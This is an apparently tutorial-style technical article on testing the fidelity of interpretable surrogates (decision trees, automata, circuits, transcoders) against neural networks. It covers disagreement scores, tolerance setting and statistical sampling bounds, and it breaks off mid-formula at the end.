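# Searching for inputs where an interpretable surrogate and the original network disagree

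## What a surrogate is and what a disagreement shows

An interpretable surrogate is a simple model that stands in for a trained neural network, the *original*, so that people can follow how inputs lead to outputs. The surrogate might be a decision tree with a dozen questions or a diagram of a small part of the network's internal computation. Researchers build surrogates because networks often predict better than models a person can read directly, but people still have to decide whether to rely on the predictions. A surrogate helps with that decision only if it has *fidelity*, meaning that its outputs closely match the original's over a stated set of inputs. The most direct test of fidelity is to look for inputs on which the two models give different answers.

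The motive for building surrogates has changed little since the 1990s. In *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, Craven and Shavlik wanted users to understand how a learning system reaches its decisions before trusting it, and hoped that a readable model might reveal unnoticed patterns in the data. On their four datasets, the networks were more accurate than the trees that standard algorithms learned from the same data. Their program TREPAN recovered part of that advantage by growing a tree from the network instead. On heart-disease data, the network was right 84.5% of the time, an ordinary tree 71.0%, and TREPAN's tree 81.8%.

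Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, objects to surrogates because they must be wrong somewhere, since one that matched the original everywhere would make the original unnecessary. Her argument shows that a perfect surrogate could replace the network, but not that a perfect surrogate can't exist. A network with millions of weights can compute something that a short set of rules also computes. Still, her claim describes the surrogates people actually build well. TREPAN's trees, for example, agreed with their networks on between 85.7% and 95.9% of test examples, depending on the dataset. Rudin gives the example of a surrogate with 90% agreement, which is wrong a tenth of the time, and a user who doesn't know which tenth can't safely rely on the rest.

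### Kinds of surrogate

A **decision tree** tests features of the input one after another and follows the answers to a leaf, which holds the prediction. TREPAN grows its tree by querying the network. Ordinary tree-learning algorithms have few examples in the lower branches, so TREPAN generates new inputs that satisfy all the conditions along a branch and labels them with the network's output. It always expands the node that receives the most inputs on which the tree and network disagree. A **rule list** is a chain of if-then statements. *NN2Rules* (2022) extracts one from a network and measures fidelity on all test instances and again on those the network gets wrong, since people often want an explanation in order to debug. *Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers* (2024) applies the query-based approach to much larger models, classifiers built on the language model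 BERT.

A **finite automaton** is a suitable surrogate for a network that reads sequences. It has a fixed number of states, moves between them as it reads each symbol, and accepts or rejects the sequence according to its final state. *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2017) builds one with a learning algorithm that uses two kinds of query. A membership query checks whether the network accepts a given sequence, which only requires running the network on it. An equivalence query checks whether a proposed automaton matches the network on all sequences and, if it doesn't, returns one on which they differ. This requires a search for disagreement, and Weiss and colleagues expect that the search has no tractable exact solution.

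A **circuit** is a subset of the original network's components, or of the connections between them, that is claimed to be enough to produce one behaviour. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) treats the network as a graph and the circuit as a subgraph with its own input–output function. That function is not fully defined until the tester decides what to do with everything outside the circuit. *Ablation* means replacing a component's activation (the number or vector it passes on) with another value, or switching the component partly or wholly off. Zero ablation uses zeros, mean ablation uses an average over a bank of prompts, and resample ablation uses the activation from a run on a second input, the *patch input*.

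With resample ablation, a circuit's output therefore depends on two inputs, and uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write it as $C(x, \tilde{x})$ in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*. In one of their test cases, $x$ is a sentence in which two people go somewhere and one gives the other an object, and the language model GPT-2 small has to supply the recipient's name. The circuit processes $x$ while every connection outside the circuit carries values from another sentence, $\tilde{x}$. Because values are replaced separately for each connection, a single component can send its true output to one later component and a substituted output to another. The choice of ablation is part of the surrogate, and Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* that changing the ablation can change which of two equally large circuits looks more faithful.

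A **replacement layer** is a module trained to imitate part of the network with only a few of its units active on any input, in the hope that a person can interpret each one. A sparse autoencoder is trained this way to reconstruct a layer's activations. A transcoder, as *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* describes it, approximates a whole MLP layer (the feed-forward part of a transformer) with a wider, sparser one. *Circuit Tracing*, from the AI company Anthropic, replaces all the MLPs of an 18-layer language model with a "cross-layer" transcoder. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Mechanism* distinguishes two forms of the resulting replacement model. The full form uses the transcoder's reconstructions as they are, while the local form adds back the reconstruction error to restore the original MLP outputs. Comparing the local form with the original on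 the prompt that supplied the errors therefore tells a tester nothing, because the two match by construction.

The loosest kind of surrogate starts as a **written explanation** of a neuron, such as "active on the names of months". It becomes a surrogate when a person or another model uses it to predict the neuron's activation on particular texts, and those predictions can differ from the real activations. Passing a check supports an explanation only if the check could have refuted it, a condition that *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) borrows from the philosophy of science. A description vague enough to fit any activation pattern therefore gains no support from passing.

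### From rule extraction to adversarial tests

Researchers were extracting automata from recurrent networks by 1992, as the references in the mid-1990s *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules* show. In *Using Sampling and Queries to Extract Rules from Trained Neural Networks*, Craven and Shavlik (1994) treated rule extraction as a learning problem instead of a search through possible rules. They observed that querying a trained network takes little computation, so a learner can also use inputs outside the training data. The queries served mainly to build the surrogate. Craven and Shavlik, and TREPAN's successors, mostly judged the surrogate by counting how often it agreed with the network on a held-out test set.

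In differential testing, named in the late 1990s, software engineers feed one input to several programs that should behave alike, such as two compilers for the same language, and treat any difference in the results as a sign of a bug in at least one of them. Around 2017 researchers began to do the same with neural networks, running one image through several independently trained classifiers. The equivalence queries of Weiss and colleagues, also from 2017, apply a similar idea to a network and its surrogate.

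Circuits came later, and in 2022 Chan and colleagues justified resample ablation as a way of testing claims about a network's internals. Most evaluations of circuits still reported an average over prompts from the task. In 2024 uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso proposed reporting the worst cases as well. In 2026 Hadad and colleagues used a *verifier*, a program that proves a property for every input in a region, to certify agreement between circuit and network without sampling.

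### Rate and maximum

Let $f$ be the original network and $g$ the surrogate. The *input domain* $\mathcal{X}$ is the set of inputs on which $g$ is claimed to be faithful, and the search is limited to this set. A *disagreement score* $D(f(x), g(x))$ measures how far apart the two outputs are on input $x$, and is zero when they are identical. The tolerance $\tau$ is the largest score the claim allows, and a *counterexample* is any $x$ in $\mathcal{X}$ whose score exceeds $\tau$.

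The *disagreement rate* is the probability that an input drawn from a stated distribution $P$ is a counterexample:

$$\text{rate} = \Pr_{x \sim P}\big[\,D(f(x), g(x)) > \tau\,\big].$$

The *maximum disagreement* is the largest score anywhere in the domain:

$$\text{maximum} = \max_{x \in \mathcal{X}} D(f(x), g(x)).$$

If a classifier's score is 0 when the two labels match and 1 when they differ, the fidelity that Craven and Shavlik measured on a test set estimates one minus the disagreement rate. Many evaluations use the mean score. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), which treats explanations in general as surrogate models, defines a surrogate's error as the expected discrepancy over a distribution of questions about the network. A small mean limits the rate, since by Markov's inequality the rate is at most the mean divided by $\tau$. It puts no comparable limit on the maximum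 score, because the score can be very large on a set of inputs too small to affect the mean much. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) separates a faithfulness measure into its comparisons, how it assesses each one and how it aggregates the results. The rate and the maximum can use the same comparisons and assess them the same way, and differ only in how they aggregate the results.

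Computing the maximum requires a domain of inputs but no probability distribution over them. *On the Safety of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Wei, Nair and colleagues, 2022) uses the same formula to compare a model with a reference model that experts regard as safe. It calls for a domain that includes every input the model might conceivably receive, however improbable, such as a patient with a body temperature of 27°C. For images and other high-dimensional data, where most points in the space are unlike anything real, it suggests the union of balls of some radius around known examples.

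A tiny case shows how far the numbers can diverge. Let both inputs run from 0 to 1, let the surrogate be $g(x_1, x_2) = x_1$, and let the original be

$$f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 - 5\max(0,\; x_1 + x_2 - 1.86).$$

This very small network has one hidden unit and a direct connection from $x_1$ to the output. It equals the surrogate everywhere except in a triangle at the corner where both inputs are close to 1. If the score is the absolute difference between the outputs and the tolerance is 0.1, the score exceeds the tolerance only where $x_1 + x_2$ exceeds 1.88, a triangle with two sides of length 0.12 and an area of 0.0072. For inputs distributed uniformly on the square, the models agree within the tolerance on 99.28% of them, and the mean score is about 0.0023. At (1, 1), however, the surrogate outputs 1 and the network outputs 0.3, so the maximum disagreement is 0.7. Someone who acts on outputs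 above 0.5 would act on the surrogate's output there but not on the network's.

Now suppose that users only send the network inputs from the small square where both values are at least 0.9. Neither function has changed and the maximum is still 0.7, but the disagreement rate is now 68%. The rate depends on the input distribution as well as the two models, so the 0.72% rate for the uniform distribution may not hold for another.

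### What a counterexample settles, and what an empty search leaves open

The claim that $f$ and $g$ agree to within $\tau$ throughout the domain means that their maximum disagreement is at most $\tau$, so one counterexample refutes it. Anyone can check a counterexample by running both models on it, without trusting the method that found it. The algorithm of Weiss and colleagues includes this check. It compares the proposed automaton with a rough abstraction of the network, and when the two differ on a word, it runs that word through the network itself before returning it. Claims about the rate of disagreement are harder to refute. In the example, the point (1, 1) refutes agreement over the square, but it doesn't refute the true statement that fewer than 1% of uniformly drawn inputs are counterexamples.

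Someone defending a refuted surrogate has one good reply, that the input lies outside the surrogate's domain. This is sometimes right, but a defender can say it after the fact about almost any input that exposes a disagreement, so it helps to have the domain in writing before the search starts. For circuits, a counterexample is a pair made up of an input and a patch input, so the defender can dispute the patch input too. Geng and colleagues point out that replacing signals makes the retained components compute under conditions unlike those in the intact network, and a defender can blame the disagreement on those conditions.

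A counterexample doesn't show which model is wrong about the world. Fidelity treats the original as right by definition, but the original can also make mistakes. Weiss and colleagues extracted automata from recurrent networks that had reached 100% accuracy on both training and test data, and the extraction turned up words that some of the networks misclassified. Wei and colleagues treat a large deviation as a reason to investigate, since one model may have picked up a useful pattern that the other lacks. They care as much about where the maximum deviation occurs as about its size.

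A search that finds no disagreement is much weaker evidence. It supports the claim that the models agree only to the extent that the search could have found a counterexample if one existed. In the example, the models differ badly at the corner, yet 100 uniform draws miss every counterexample with probability $0.9928^{100}$, or about 49%. A search that follows the slope of the disagreement score does no better from most starting points, because the score is exactly zero outside the corner and there is no slope to follow. Weiss and colleagues note the same limit in a far more careful search, where the automaton is not guaranteed to match the network even when it coincides with their abstraction of the network. Hadad and colleagues similarly warn that, for circuits, agreement on any finite set of points can break under small changes to the input.

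A surrogate can match the original network's outputs on every input searched and still compute them differently. Rudin gives the example of a model that uses age and criminal history, but not race, to predict whether a released prisoner will be arrested again. Race correlates with both in the data, so a surrogate that relies on race could mimic the model well. A search can still catch that surrogate if the domain lets it vary race while holding age and history fixed. Searching over outputs cannot catch every such difference. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* describes a Boolean toy model with a known mechanism of several successive steps, for which the transcoder matched the behaviour but learned a sum of single-step circuits instead. A tester would have to compare the intermediate steps, or intervene on them, to expose the difference.

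## Choosing a score for disagreement

A search for counterexamples moves towards inputs with a high disagreement score $D$, so the choice of $D$ determines what kind of counterexample it finds. Some scores compare the two models' outputs, and others compare activations or features inside the network.

### Scores that compare outputs

The simplest score is 1 when the two models give different labels and 0 when they agree. It suits a surrogate whose users act on the label alone. It is hard to maximize because it stays at 0 until the search reaches an input where the labels differ. On a continuous domain its maximum is also nearly always 1, because the labels differ on inputs between the two models' decision boundaries, and those boundaries rarely coincide exactly. Finding a single disagreement is therefore usually uninformative, though the rate of disagreement is still useful.

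A *logit* is the raw number a network computes for each possible answer before the softmax function turns these numbers into probabilities. The logit margin between answers $a$ and $b$ is the difference between their logits, and the score is the gap between the two models' margins:

$$D_{\text{margin}} = \big|(z^f_a - z^f_b) - (z^g_a - z^g_b)\big|.$$

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) is a guide to experiments that replace a network's internal activations with those from another run. When scores conflict, Heimersheim and Nanda trust logit differences most. Components of a transformer mostly add to the logits, so a component's effect on the logit difference depends little on what the others do. Its effect on a probability depends heavily on the starting point, so two extra units of logit can add one percentage point or forty. *Answer, Assemble, Ace*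 (2024) points out that logits also show when a model demotes an answer. After the softmax, a demoted answer and an ordinary one can both have probabilities near zero. However, logit scales differ between models, which matters when the surrogate is a separately trained model.

A margin ignores every answer outside the chosen pair. Suppose the original's logits are 5 for "Mary", 2 for "John" and 3 for "the", and the surrogate's are 5, 2 and 9. Both margins between "Mary" and "John" are 3, but the surrogate outputs "the". Another mistake is to score the surrogate's margin in favour of the correct answer without subtracting the original's. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) separates closeness to the original's predictions from closeness to the true labels, and only the first is fidelity. Heimersheim and Nanda describe attention heads that consistently make a network's answers worse.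 A circuit that leaves out these heads can do better on the task than the network, and a performance score would count this difference in the circuit's favour.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the whole output distributions. With the original's probabilities $p_i$ and the surrogate's $q_i$,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(f \,\|\, g) = \sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{q_i},$$

measured in nats because the logarithm is natural. The order of the arguments matters. With the original first, the score is high when the surrogate gives little probability to an answer the original considers likely. If the original gives a harmful answer 5% of the time and the surrogate gives it 0.01%, the divergence is 0.26 with the original first and 0.05 with the surrogate first. Putting the surrogate first is better for finding answers that the surrogate offers and the original almost never would. uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso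 put the original first.

KL can also become infinite for reasons unrelated to fidelity. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, saw this with the language model Pythia-160M, where rounding turned very small probabilities into exact zeros. A search that maximizes KL would favor such inputs. One remedy is to raise very low logits so that none lies more than $B$ below the largest. *Learning to Infer* (2026) shows that, with $K$ possible answers, a limit like this raises the KL by at most $Ke^{-B}$, which is about five billionths of a nat for 50,000 answers and $B = 30$.

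### Three pairs of distributions

Suppose each model chooses among three answers. The table gives three pairs of output distributions and their scores. The margin is between the first two answers and equals the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities.

| Pair | Original | Surrogate | Label | Margin difference | KL, original first | KL, surrogate first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.40, 0.30, 0.30 | same | 4.30 | 0.81 | 1.68 |
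| B | 0.41, 0.40, 0.19 | 0.40, 0.41, 0.19 | flips | 0.05 | 0.00025 | 0.00025 |
| C | 0.9998, 0.0001, 0.0001 | 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | same | 4.63 | 0.019 | 0.073 |

For pair A, the KL with the original first is

$$0.98\ln\frac{0.98}{0.40} + 2 \times 0.01\ln\frac{0.01}{0.30} = 0.878 - 0.068 = 0.81.$$

For pair B the third answer contributes nothing, and the other two give

$$0.41\ln\frac{0.41}{0.40} + 0.40\ln\frac{0.40}{0.41} = 0.00025.$$

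Pair A's KL is more than 3,000 times pair B's, but only pair B changes the label. Which disagreement matters depends on how the surrogate is used. If a clinic refers every case below 90% confidence to a doctor, relying on the surrogate would lead it to make the wrong referral decision in pair A but would make almost no difference in pair B.

Pair C has the largest margin difference of the three, but its KL is small because both models are nearly certain of the same answer. *Learning to Infer* gives a bound that explains this. If no logit is off by more than $c$, the KL with the original first is at most $e^{2c}(1 - p_{\max})$, where $p_{\max}$ is the original's highest probability. In pair C, $c$ is about 2.31 and the bound is 0.020, close to the actual 0.019. A KL search can therefore miss large logit errors on inputs where the original is almost certain.

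### Confidence and near-ties

KL can still be high just because the original is confident, when the surrogate spreads its probability widely. If the surrogate always gives the three answers equal probability, the KL with the original as first argument is $\ln 3$ minus the entropy of the original's output, so the search returns the original's most confident predictions. The worst KL cases that uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso found for the "greater-than" circuit, which completes a range of years, have a benign explanation roughly like this one.

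Margin differences have a similar bias. If a surrogate's logits are all nine tenths of the original's, it never changes a label, but its margin is off by 0.2 when the original's margin is 2 and by 2 when the original's margin is 20. Wu and colleagues measured the effect on prompts where a model has to choose a singular or plural verb. They recorded how much the model's preference between the two forms shifted when a prompt that calls for one replaced a prompt that calls for the other. The raw gap between circuit and network tended to grow with the size of this shift.

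Dividing the gap by the original's behaviour replaces this bias with another, because the ratio becomes very large where the original has almost no preference. For one prompt in GPT-2 small, Wu and colleagues found a ratio of 0.267 with a circuit of 31 connections and about 80 with a larger one, while most prompts built on the same template had low ratios. They attribute the extreme values mainly to small denominators. A tester who wants a ratio can set a minimum for the original's behaviour and search only inputs above it.

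Near-ties such as pair B need a different remedy. Let $a$ be the original's top answer and $b$ the surrogate's. The score

$$D_{\text{flip}} = \min\big(z^f_a - z^f_b,\; z^g_b - z^g_a\big)$$

is high only if each model clearly prefers its own answer. Pair B scores 0.025, while a reversal from (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) to (0.05, 0.90, 0.05) scores 2.89. If the tester fixes $a$ and $b$ before searching, the score is negative where the models agree, and an optimizer can follow its slope towards a flip. This score does miss pair A entirely.

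In *Revisiting Differential Verification*, Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024) study whether a pruned network still behaves like the original. They distinguish *ε-equivalence*, where the outputs differ by less than $\varepsilon$ on every input in a set, from *Top-1 equivalence*, where the labels match on every input. To handle near-ties, they add a version of Top-1 equivalence that ignores inputs on which the reference network's confidence is below a threshold. This works poorly if the network is badly calibrated, because it can then be confident on exactly the inputs it gets wrong.

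### Scores inside the network

For a replacement layer, a tester can compare the reconstructed activation with the real one. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, use the largest error in any single coordinate as the score. They call a sparse autoencoder or transcoder $\delta$-equivalent to the layer it imitates if this error never exceeds $\delta$ over a stated set of activations. The score is easy to maximize and a verifier can certify a bound on it, but it misses errors spread over many coordinates. For example, if the reconstruction is off by 0.1 in each of the 768 coordinates of a GPT-2 small activation, the score is 0.1, but a later neuron that adds up the coordinates with signs matching the errors receives an error of 76.8.

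A large error, on the other hand, may never reach the output. *Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verifications of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers* (2026) includes a lemma that bounds how much a layer's error can change the output. If each later layer multiplies a difference by at most a factor $\alpha$, then an error of size $\delta$ changes the output by at most $\delta$ times the product of those factors. After three layers with $\alpha = 0.5$, an error of 1 has shrunk to at most 0.125, and after three layers with $\alpha = 2$ it may have grown to 8. The actual effect can be smaller than this bound, and later layers may remove the error entirely. A tester who finds a large layer error should therefore put the reconstruction back into the network, run the remaining layers and score the final output. If the output doesn't change, the error is a flaw in the account of that layer but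 not a counterexample to a claim about outputs. The flaw may still matter to someone who reads the layer's features.

The *Jaccard index* measures the overlap between two sets of active features. It divides the number of features in both sets by the number in either, so 1 means identical sets and 0 means no overlap. Ladner and Althoff compared the 20 most active features on a sentence with those on a paraphrase. When they replaced one content word with a synonym, the index in the worst layer fell to 0.27 for GPT-2's sparse autoencoder (about 8 or 9 shared features out of 20), but only to 0.70 for its transcoder (about 16).

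These numbers compare the surrogate with itself on two inputs, since the original has no such features. The index therefore measures how stable the explanation is. Ladner and Althoff give the extreme case of a surrogate with the same features active on every input, which would score a perfect 1 while being unfaithful. A low index is also ambiguous, because the original's behaviour may really have changed. In their tests, the original changed its predicted next word on 21% of the single-synonym paraphrases. A more useful search looks for paraphrases that barely change the original's output but completely change the active features.

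The index also depends on what counts as active. *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) counts every nonzero feature and reports the share that became active separately from the share that dropped out, since a single overlap figure combines the two. The index is undefined when both sets are empty, so a search program needs a rule for that case.

### How often KL prefers the worse circuit

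Geng and colleagues tested whether circuits with better KL scores agree better with the original network. They used four tasks on pretrained language models with published circuits (the "Human suite") and ten tasks on small models with known mechanisms. They ran four automatic circuit-finding methods, each with 30 random seeds per task, and made every circuit the same size as the published or known one. They scored each circuit by its average KL from the original network on 100 prompts, using resample ablation. On 100 other prompts, they measured how often the circuit gave the same answer as the intact network, except on the greater-than task, where they counted valid answers. A pair of circuits is *misranked* if the one with the better KL score does worse on this second test.

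| Method (Human suite, resampling) | How it chooses connections | Pairs misranked | Average loss in misranked pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | estimates each effect from gradients | 15.9% | 1.82 points |
| EAP-IG | averages gradients over several steps | 24.4% | 1.10 points |
| ACDC | prunes connections after patching them | 20.6% | 0.87 points |
| Edge-SP | learns which connections to keep | 13.2% | 1.96 points |

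The loss is how many percentage points worse the preferred circuit does on the second test. The losses are small on average, and with 100 test prompts each prompt counts for one point, so chance probably explains some of the reversals, but it is unlikely to explain all of them. In a separate experiment, Geng and colleagues made circuits by swapping components in and out of the published ones, and 333 of the 2,879 pairs misranked under resampling had a loss of at least five points.

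Other output scores did only slightly better on the circuits that the four methods found. KL misranked 18.0% of the Human pairs, compared with 16.4% for a logit-difference score and 17.6% for a probability-difference score. Geng and colleagues mainly blame the signals that ablation substitutes. To test this, they restored some of the intact network's signals outside the circuits in 100 misranked pairs. KL then ranked the better circuit higher in 96 of them. The researchers allowed up to 50 attempts per pair, so some success was likely, but they counted a repair only if it also worked on new prompts.

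These rates don't carry over directly to a search for counterexamples, because the study compares circuits by their average over prompts, while a search compares inputs for one circuit. The same problem still arises, because closeness in probability and agreement on the answer are different quantities. The two models may give the same answer on the input with the highest KL and different answers on one with a much lower KL. A tester who maximizes KL should keep many high-scoring inputs and check both models' answers on each. Comparing only the worst KL scores is also a risky way to choose between two surrogates.

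### Setting the tolerance and reporting the result

The tester has to fix the tolerance $\tau$ before the search, because anyone who fixes it afterwards can place it just above the worst score found. Ladner and Althoff call a replacement layer faithful if $\delta$ is "sufficiently small", which leaves the tester to supply the number. The best place to start is the decision that the surrogate supports. If users act on labels, a KL tolerance can follow from how close a call they are willing to overlook. Let $m$ be the gap between the original's two highest probabilities. For the surrogate to prefer another answer, the probabilities must change by at least $m$ in total. By Pinsker's inequality, the total change is at most $\sqrt{2 D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$, so a flip requires

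$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} \geq \frac{m^2}{2}.$$

A tolerance of 0.005 nats therefore guarantees matching labels wherever the original network's top label leads by more than ten percentage points. This tolerance is strict, since pair A far exceeds it and still keeps its label.

If no decision determines the tolerance, the original network's own variation can help the tester judge how large it should be. Ladner and Althoff put a coordinate error of 1 in context by noting that rewording the input changed the original's activations by similar amounts. The tester can measure this variation on inputs set aside for it, then record the score, tolerance and domain together. Rounding error needs a separate, much smaller allowance. Geng and colleagues treat two scores as tied when they differ by about one part in a million.

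The score that the search maximizes can differ from the one in the claim. If the claim concerns labels, the search needs a smoother score, such as $D_{\text{flip}}$ or KL, and the tester then checks the labels on the inputs the search finds. Similarly, for patching experiments, Heimersheim and Nanda recommend continuous scores for exploring and accept discrete ones for confirming a finding, because people often care about whether the model gets the answer right. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov et al., 2023) reports both kinds of score for the same interventions, using the fractional change in logit difference and the share of predictions that flipped.

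An input counts as a counterexample only if it exceeds the tolerance on the score used in the claim, however high its other score is. Heimersheim and Nanda advise computing several scores, since each takes little compute once the model has run, and regard agreement among them as stronger evidence than any single score. Agreement can still mislead, as Geng and colleagues found in the Human suite, where the worse circuit scored better on all three of their scores in 1,354 of 15,948 comparisons of automatically found circuits.

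## What random sampling can rule out

Once the tester has fixed a score and a tolerance, the simplest search is to draw inputs at random, run both models on each one and count the counterexamples. If the sample contains none, a short calculation still gives an upper limit on the disagreement rate.

### The zero-failure bound

Let $r$ be the true disagreement rate under the distribution $P$, and let the tester draw $n$ inputs from $P$ independently. Each draw misses the counterexamples with probability $1-r$, so all $n$ draws miss them with probability $(1-r)^n$. If $r$ is at least $\varepsilon$, then

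$$(1-r)^n \le (1-\varepsilon)^n \le e^{-\varepsilon n}.$$

The tester picks a small probability $\delta$ of being fooled and sets $e^{-\varepsilon n}$ equal to it, which gives $\varepsilon = \ln(1/\delta)/n$. After $n$ clean samples, the tester can therefore claim with confidence $1-\delta$ that

$$r < \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{n}.$$

For 95% confidence, $\ln 20$ is about 3, so the limit is about $3/n$, which statisticians call the rule of three. About 3,000 clean samples thus bound the disagreement rate at 0.1%. A surrogate with that rate would disagree with the network about 1,000 times in a million uses. Lowering the limit to one expected disagreement in a million uses takes about three million clean samples. Raising the confidence takes far fewer extra samples. At the 0.1% limit, going from 95% to 99.9% confidence takes about 6,900 samples instead of 3,000.

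The 95% means that if the disagreement rate were 0.1% or higher, at least 95% of such tests would find a counterexample. It doesn't mean there is a 95% probability that this surrogate's rate is below 0.1%, because that probability also depends on how common bad surrogates were to begin with.

A sample that contains counterexamples still gives an upper limit on their rate, but a higher one. One counterexample in 3,000 draws raises the 95% limit from 0.10% to 0.16%, and two raise it to 0.21%. The tester has to fix the sample size beforehand and report every result. Otherwise, someone could discard each sample that contains a counterexample and draw again until one contains none, which would take about 20 attempts on average if the true rate is 0.1%.

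### Bounding a high percentile of the score

The zero-failure bound requires choosing a tolerance, the largest disagreement that doesn't count as a failure. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso instead bound a high percentile of the score, such as the 99th, which 99% of inputs don't exceed. This shows how large the disagreements get without requiring a tolerance. For the circuits they tested, the worst scores were far above the mean.

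Write $x_p$ for the true percentile, with $p = 0.99$ for the 99th. The tester sorts the $n$ scores from low to high and takes the one at position $\lceil (p+s)n \rceil$, where $s$ is a small slack. Call this score $\hat{x}_p$. It falls below $x_p$ only if at least $\lceil (p+s)n \rceil$ of the samples scored below $x_p$. Each sample does so with probability $p$, so the number that do follows a binomial distribution, and

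$$\Pr(\hat{x}_p \ge x_p) = F_{\text{Binom}}\big(\lceil (p+s)n \rceil - 1;\; n, p\big),$$

where $F_{\text{Binom}}$ is the probability that the binomial count is no larger than its first argument. Two standard inequalities give simpler but looser guarantees. By the Chernoff bound, the probability is at least $1 - \exp(-n\,D_{\mathrm{KL}})$, where the divergence is between two coin flips with success probabilities $p+s$ and $p$. By Hoeffding's inequality, it is at least $1 - \exp(-2ns^2)$. uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso computed the number of samples each formula requires:

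| Percentile | Confidence | Slack | Exact | Chernoff | Hoeffding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95th | 95% | 0.04 | 59 | 122 | 937 |
| 95th | 95% | 0.01 | 1,282 | 2,659 | 14,979 |
| 95th | 99% | 0.01 | 2,437 | 4,088 | 23,026 |
| 99th | 95% | 0.005 | 1,049 | 1,937 | 59,915 |
| 99th | 99% | 0.005 | 1,736 | 2,978 | 92,104 |
| 99.9th | 99.9% | 0.0005 | 31,236 | 44,987 | 13,815,511 |

With 1,049 samples, a slack of 0.005 means that the tester reports the sixth-highest score. A tester who reports the single highest score needs only 299 samples for the same confidence, because the probability that 299 draws all fall below the 99th percentile is $0.99^{299}$, just under 5%. The additional 750 samples give a tighter limit, since the highest of 299 scores may be far above the 99th percentile. Hoeffding's formula gives 442 times as many samples as necessary in the last row, because it doesn't account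 for how little the binomial count varies when $p$ is close to 1.

### Why no sample size bounds the maximum

Raising $p$ towards 1 makes the required sample grow without limit, and the maximum lies beyond every percentile below 100. The earlier two-input example shows why more samples don't help. Its network differs from the surrogate $g(x_1,x_2)=x_1$ only near the corner (1, 1). Let $w$ control the width of that corner:

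$$f_w(x_1,x_2) = x_1 - \frac{0.7}{w}\max(0,\; x_1+x_2-2+w).$$

For every $w$ between 0 and 1, the maximum disagreement is 0.7, at (1, 1), but the disagreement rate at tolerance 0.1 is $18w^2/49$. The earlier network has $w = 0.14$, so its rate is 0.72%, and 3,000 uniform draws would almost certainly find a counterexample. At $w = 0.001$ the rate is about 0.00004%, and a million uniform draws miss every counterexample with probability 69%. For any sample size, a small enough $w$ makes the sample likely to miss every counterexample, even though the maximum disagreement is still 0.7.

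To put an upper bound on the maximum, the tester needs information beyond the sampled scores, such as a limit on how fast the score can change. At $w = 0.14$ the score changes by at most 5 per unit of either input. If the tester divides the square into a 50 by 50 grid and checks the centre of each cell, no point differs from the nearest checked point by more than 0.01 in either input, so the maximum exceeds the highest score on the grid by at most 0.1. That takes 2,500 runs. The same spacing with ten inputs would take $50^{10}$ runs, or about $10^{17}$.

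Alternatively, if the claim covers only a finite set of prompts, such as those that fit a template, the tester may be able to run them all and find the largest disagreement. A random sample can miss that disagreement, even if the sample covers most of the set. If one of ten million prompts is bad, a random selection of a million different prompts has a 90% chance of missing it.

*Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988) gives an extreme case in which the set to be learned contains a single binary string of length $m$. A learner who must name the string exactly, and can only propose strings or ask about them, needs $2^m - 1$ questions in the worst case. A learner who only has to be right about nearly all random draws needs a number of examples that grows in proportion to $m$. If the draws never include the hidden string, that learner can name any string that hasn't come up. A surrogate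 can pass a random test in the same way. If a network behaves differently on one secret 40-bit input, a surrogate that ignores the secret will match the network on almost all random inputs but be wrong on that one, and a tester with nothing to guide the search has about a trillion candidates to check.

### Samples that share an input

The bounds above need independent samples. Tests of circuits can easily violate this requirement because each one uses both an input and a patch input. For example, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso drew 1,000 inputs and 1,000 patch inputs and ran every combination. Each input appears in 1,000 of the resulting million pairs, so they provide far less evidence than a million independent pairs would.

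Suppose one patch input in a thousand makes the circuit fail regardless of the other input. The disagreement rate over pairs is then 0.1%, and a million independent pairs would contain about 1,000 counterexamples. But the crossed design tries only 1,000 patch inputs. With probability $0.999^{1000}$, or about 37%, it includes no failure-causing patch input, and none of its million pairs shows a disagreement.

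uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso therefore count the million pairs as 1,000 samples, which they regard as an underestimate. With a slack of 0.005, this gives 93.4% confidence for the 99th percentile. A tester who wants the binomial formula to apply exactly can use each input and each patch input in only one pair. In a separate run they drew a million pairs independently, and there a slack of 0.0005 was enough for 98.9% confidence at the 95th percentile.

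The same problem affects tests on ordinary text. A replacement layer processes every token of a document, and neighbouring tokens share most of their context. A hundred documents of a thousand tokens each may provide little more evidence about rare kinds of document than a hundred samples, so it is safer to count documents, not tokens, as samples.

### Checking a surrogate that keeps changing

A tester who finds a counterexample usually repairs the surrogate and tests it again, which gives it another chance to pass by luck. If ten versions all have a disagreement rate just above 0.1% and each is tested on a fresh sample of 3,000, the chance that at least one passes is $1 - 0.95^{10}$, about 40%.

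Angluin meets this problem in replacing equivalence queries with random sampling. She regards the random version as a practical substitute when the source of answers is a human expert who can't be expected to judge equivalence correctly, and notes that a 1976 method for learning grammars already included such tests. Her solution is to make each check larger than the one before. The $i$-th check uses

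$$q_i = \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\Big(\ln\frac{1}{\delta} + i\ln 2\Big)$$

samples, rounded up. A version with a disagreement rate above $\varepsilon$ passes that check with probability at most

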